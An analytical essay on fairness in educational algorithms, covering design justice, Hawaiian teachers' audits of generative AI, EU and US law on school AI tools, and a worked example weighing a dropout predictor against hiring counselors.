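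Madaio and colleagues want researchers to adopt design justice, an approach they take from the scholar and designer Sasha Costanza-Chock. It starts from the idea that every design benefits some groups and burdens others. Designers should therefore ask what values are built into a product, and the communities most affected should have a real part in making it. Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020) opens with an airport body scanner. A security officer presses a button for male or female, and the machine flags any part of the passenger's body that differs from the expected shape, so officers often search transgender passengers such as Costanza-Chock. More accurate sensors would not fix this, because the machine would still compare every passenger with either a male or a female shape.

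Madaio and colleagues nevertheless doubt that adding more kinds of people to a design team is enough. Companies often invite users late and treat their presence as approval of decisions already made, which critics call "participation-washing". Newcomers may also have to accept the team's existing ideas about what counts as evidence, so a more diverse team could build much the same product. Madaio and colleagues cite Google, which fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI research group, after they questioned the company's diversity efforts and criticized large AI systems. Participants may also do a lot of unpaid work for a project that mainly benefits the researchers.

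Madaio and colleagues want community members to have an equal say in a project's goals from the start, to be paid properly, and to be able to end the project if it can't be made fair. A school board could check most of this by asking when a vendor first consulted students, what it changed as a result, and whether anyone it consulted could have ended the project.

The worry that newcomers will absorb the team's ideas is harder to test. Suppose Black parents on a design panel ask for software that insists on mainstream English, as Delpit's argument suggests some would. A critic could say that they have absorbed the dominant norm, but she would then be giving herself the final say instead of the parents. Participation has to allow participants to disagree with the critics.

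People without technical training seem to judge fairness differently from experts. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 such people to assess a model that rates borrowers as good or bad credit risks. They chose which characteristics to protect, which fairness measure to apply to each, and how large a gap to accept. Experts usually check a few legally protected characteristics, often with the same measure for all, and a common standard allows a gap of up to 10 percent. The participants looked well beyond the legally protected characteristics, set stricter limits, and sometimes wanted to invent their own measures. The study was about credit, not schooling, and because the task was to make the ratings fair, participants had little room to ask whether lenders should use them. Still, a district that let parents choose the measures in a parity audit might get a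 stricter audit.

### What teachers in Hawaii wanted to check

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) went further and asked teachers to design the audit. Hawaii's policy since 1987 has been to teach Hawaiian language and culture in its public schools. The state now also encourages schools to use generative AI, which often gets Hawaiian subjects wrong.

In March 2025 the researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oahu, one of which has a program taught in Hawaiian. All but one had used AI, and 15 had used it in their teaching. The participants first discussed their own experiences, then looked at material from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a math puzzle about picking pineapples, a chat in which Captain James Cook presented his voyages to Hawaii as feats of navigation, and pictures of a Hawaiian classroom and a carved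 bamboo stamp. Finally, they sketched tools that would help them catch problems. Two groups produced as many ideas as they could in a few minutes, and the other two worked some of those ideas into storyboards.

The teachers had many objections. Pineapples recall the plantations that were part of Hawaii's colonization, and some teachers would have preferred a puzzle about taro. The classroom looked to them like one from the 1980s, and all the children in it seemed to be Polynesian, although many of the teachers' own students are not. One participant had caught ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Maui, a figure in Hawaiian legend. State standards require her students to learn these stories.

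The teachers wanted to check things that a parity audit doesn't cover. Participants in one workshop asked for a tool that would trace a source's genealogy, meaning who wrote it, who taught that person, and who taught the teacher. A proverb can have several legitimate interpretations and no answer key, so these teachers decide whether to trust an interpretation by its lineage. Others wanted to see which perspectives an answer includes and which it leaves out, such as Queen Liliuokalani's in an account of the American takeover. They also wanted students to be able to flag an answer they thought was biased and name the kind of bias.

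A parity audit would probably miss most of these problems. If every student who asks about Captain Cook gets the same flattering answer, there is no gap between groups to measure. Teachers who know the history can see what is wrong with the answer, but not all teachers know it. Some participants saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle, and some had never heard of the bamboo stamp. If teachers voted on which answers were acceptable, the vote of a teacher who had just moved from the mainland would count as much as that of one raised in the culture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers start with simpler tasks and that more experienced members of the community review what the newcomers flag.

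The participants also disagreed about who should run such a tool. One workshop favored state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. Some teachers were reluctant to put their own Hawaiian-language materials online because they feared outsiders would misuse them. Calling for "community control" therefore does not yet settle who decides.

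The study is small, and its participants were elementary school teachers who volunteered. It included no students or parents. The two researchers who ran the workshops were outsiders to the culture, as were all three who analyzed the results. Nobody has tested whether the proposed tool helps teachers catch errors. Zhao and colleagues first planned to build a general auditing tool for Hawaii's teachers, but dropped the idea because they came to think that a tool meant for every community would misrepresent knowledge that depends on local relationships.

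The participants wanted help deciding whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI for it at all. They rarely talked about getting the AI companies to improve their products. A vendor that consults teachers only on how to improve its product will miss the question of whether they should use AI.

### Refusing a tool and living with the replacement

Madaio and colleagues think that some research and some products should stop. Their clearest example is predictive policing, and they credit the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, with winning a ban on it in Los Angeles. They also mention students' campaigns against exam proctoring. These campaigns began after the software was already doing harm, and Madaio and colleagues want communities to be able to refuse such tools earlier.

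It is practical to refuse a tool early because once a school has collected data and built a model, somebody may find another use for it. Madaio and colleagues warn that a model meant to show which students need help could end up assigning grades. Refusal makes most sense when the harm comes from the tool's purpose and nobody has shown that it works. Emotion detectors fit this description well, and exam proctoring fits it wherever an open-book exam would do.

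But refusing a tool also means accepting whatever takes its place. When England dropped its calculated grades, students whose teachers had predicted cautiously lost out to students whose teachers had been generous. If the schools in the Guatemalan trial had not used the list of likely dropouts, the help would probably have gone mainly to boys. A college that replaces remote proctoring with an exam hall removes the camera from students' bedrooms, but it makes exams harder to attend for a student who lives two hours away and looks after a small child.

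After Wisconsin withdrew the dropout scores, it told its schools to keep using local data. A counselor there now has to interpret attendance and grades herself. She may do this better than the software did, or she may overlook quiet students who are failing. Because the state never recorded what help students received, it would be hard to tell whether withdrawing the scores made any difference.

### Why critics offer no solutions, and why a school board needs one

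Madaio and colleagues refuse to offer "neat solutions", which they say would undermine their argument. They think that technical fields turn moral demands into narrow fixes and then carry on as before, and they ask how calls for equity can avoid this. The Ontario repairs, which improved a dashboard but left more struggling students unnoticed, support their concern. A structural checklist could become another narrow fix if vendors simply learned to fill it in.

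A school board has to vote with the evidence it has, whereas a researcher can wait for a better study. The board's contract with a vendor may renew automatically on July 1, so a board that is still discussing the question after that date has chosen to keep the current tool.

Madaio and colleagues address most of their recommendations to other researchers. They suggest changing what funders pay for, what journals accept and what universities reward with tenure. These changes could improve future tools, but they won't help a board that has to vote in June.

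A board could at least decide in advance who has to prove what. If a tool can lead to punishment or monitors students at home, the vendor should have to show that it helps before the district buys it. If a tool only offers extra help that students can decline, it seems reasonable to try it for a year and drop it if it doesn't work. This rule is crude, and a tool can move from one category to the other, as dropout scores did in Racine, but the board can apply it without first agreeing on what justice is.

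### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places extra duties on others, which it calls high-risk. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rates. Software that concludes a student is bored because she is frowning would therefore meet the definition, but software that only notes the frown would not.

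This ban comes closest to a structural rule because it applies however accurate the software is. The guidelines mention that emotion recognition may worsen "structural imbalances of power", though mainly in reference to workers and employers.

High-risk uses are legal, but the companies that supply the tools and the schools that use them must meet certain requirements. Four uses in education are high-risk: deciding on admission or assigning students to schools and programs, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating during tests. The draft guidelines classify some common tools as follows.

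| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Software that infers students' emotions from their faces | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Grading that counts toward a final mark | High-risk |
| Live monitoring of exams | High-risk |
| Sorting students into special education programs | High-risk |
| Tutoring software that only gives feedback | Not high-risk |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk |
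| Watching hallways for bullying | Not high-risk, unless it identifies people remotely by their bodies or faces |
| Studying trends across schools | Not high-risk |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for these high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

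The requirements fit a parity audit better than a structural assessment. Suppliers have to look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The 2026 amendment also extends the exceptional permission to process sensitive data for this purpose, under strict safeguards, to schools and other users of high-risk systems, which should make it easier to compare error rates by ethnicity. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, the Act as passed in 2024 also requires them to write down whom it will affect and how it might harm those people. That overlaps with part of a structural assessment, but a school can complete it without considering whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

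The draft guidelines do not mention dropout prediction. A predictor that places students in a remedial program would probably be high-risk because of that placement. One that shows teachers a colored label and lets them decide what to do looks more like the learning analytics platforms that the European Commission excludes from that category. If so, the Act would impose the fewest requirements on a system like Wisconsin's, where the state had no plan for how schools should use the scores. Targeting whole schools would probably also fall outside the high-risk category, which makes sense, since no student gets a label. But the Act would then not cover a state's failure to help schools that it knows are failing.

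### American civil-rights law since 2025

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all public school districts. Deliberate unequal treatment violates the statute itself. Liability for unintended unequal effects, known as disparate impact, came from regulations that federal agencies wrote to enforce the statute. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private citizens can't sue under those regulations. Since then, parents who believed a tool falsely flagged Black students too often, but couldn't show that anyone intended this, have had to persuade a federal agency to act.

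Federal agencies have become much less likely to enforce disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its own Title VI regulations. The repeal did not cover the Education Department's separate regulations, but only the government can enforce those, so they do little for parents when it doesn't want to. Some state laws go further. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, allows lawsuits over state and local policies that have a discriminatory effect.

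A table of error rates by race therefore carries less legal weight than it did when Kizilcec and Lee wrote in 2020, though it can still embarrass a district or help persuade a school board. The rules against treating individuals differently by race remain strict. In Virginia, adding race to a model that predicted course grades made it less biased, but a college that made this change could now face more legal risk than one that left the bias in place.

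García Mathewson reports that Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union saw a potential civil-rights violation in Wisconsin's labels if they stigmatized students without demonstrable benefit. This legal argument comes close to a structural one because it concerns what happens to flagged students, which error rates don't measure. But it depends on the state having used race in the scores, so it might not apply to a predictor that left race out, even if that predictor stigmatized the same students.

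None of these rules covers a school's lack of counselors. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution allows a state to fund schools in a way that leaves poor districts with less. State courts have sometimes required more under their own constitutions. In the *Abbott v. Burke* cases, New Jersey's highest court ordered the state to raise spending in its poorest urban districts to match its richest districts. Such lawsuits address the conditions that critics of educational technology complain about, although they don't concern software.

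### A district chooses a dropout predictor

A hypothetical American school district has 2,000 ninth-graders, half of them poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. About 300 of the 2,000 will not graduate on time. The district has $240,000 a year to spend on the problem and plans to offer counseling to the students its software flags. It tests two products, each costing $80,000 a year, on past records.

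| | Product A, poorer students | Product A, other students | Product B, poorer students | Product B, other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will not graduate on time | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Missed students | 80 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

Products A and B each make 240 errors, so they are equally accurate overall. Since a flag leads to help, missed students matter most, and the parity audit favors Product A. Product A misses 40 percent of the students in trouble in each group, while Product B misses half of the poorer ones and a fifth of the others. Product B is more equal on two other measures. It flags the same share of both groups, and its false-alarm rates are closer, at 6.3 percent for poorer students and 7.8 percent for the others, compared with 10 and 4.4 percent for Product A.

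A structural assessment also leads the district to reject Product B, but it begins with which schools the students attend. Two of the district's high schools enroll 500 of the ninth-graders, including 150 of the 300 who will not graduate on time. Each school has had a counseling job unfilled for two years. A counselor costs $80,000 and can work closely with 50 students. The district can therefore pay for Product A and two counselors, or for three counselors and no software.

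With Product A, two counselors can see 100 flagged students, about 60 of whom are at risk. Without it, three counselors can see 150 students, and they would reach more at-risk students if more than 40 percent of those they chose were at risk. If they chose at random in the two struggling schools, about 45 of the 150, or 30 percent, would be at risk. They could instead choose students by absences and failed courses, which schools already record and which the Chicago and Philadelphia studies found to be good warning signs.

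number of at-risk students reached = students the counselors can see × share of them who are at risk

The district can check this easily by applying a simple rule, such as chronic absence or a failed course, to the same past records. If more than 40 percent of the students the rule identifies in those two schools failed to graduate on time, the structural assessment supports hiring the third counselor and buying neither product. If the share is lower, or if the vendor cuts its price enough for the district to afford the third counselor as well, Product A is the better choice. The district should still tell families how it uses the flags and delete the flags at the end of the year.

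The plan without software also has a weakness, because it puts all three counselors in two schools and leaves out the 150 at-risk students in the other schools, some of whom are poor. A parity audit of the counselors' lists would show how many of these students the district was missing.
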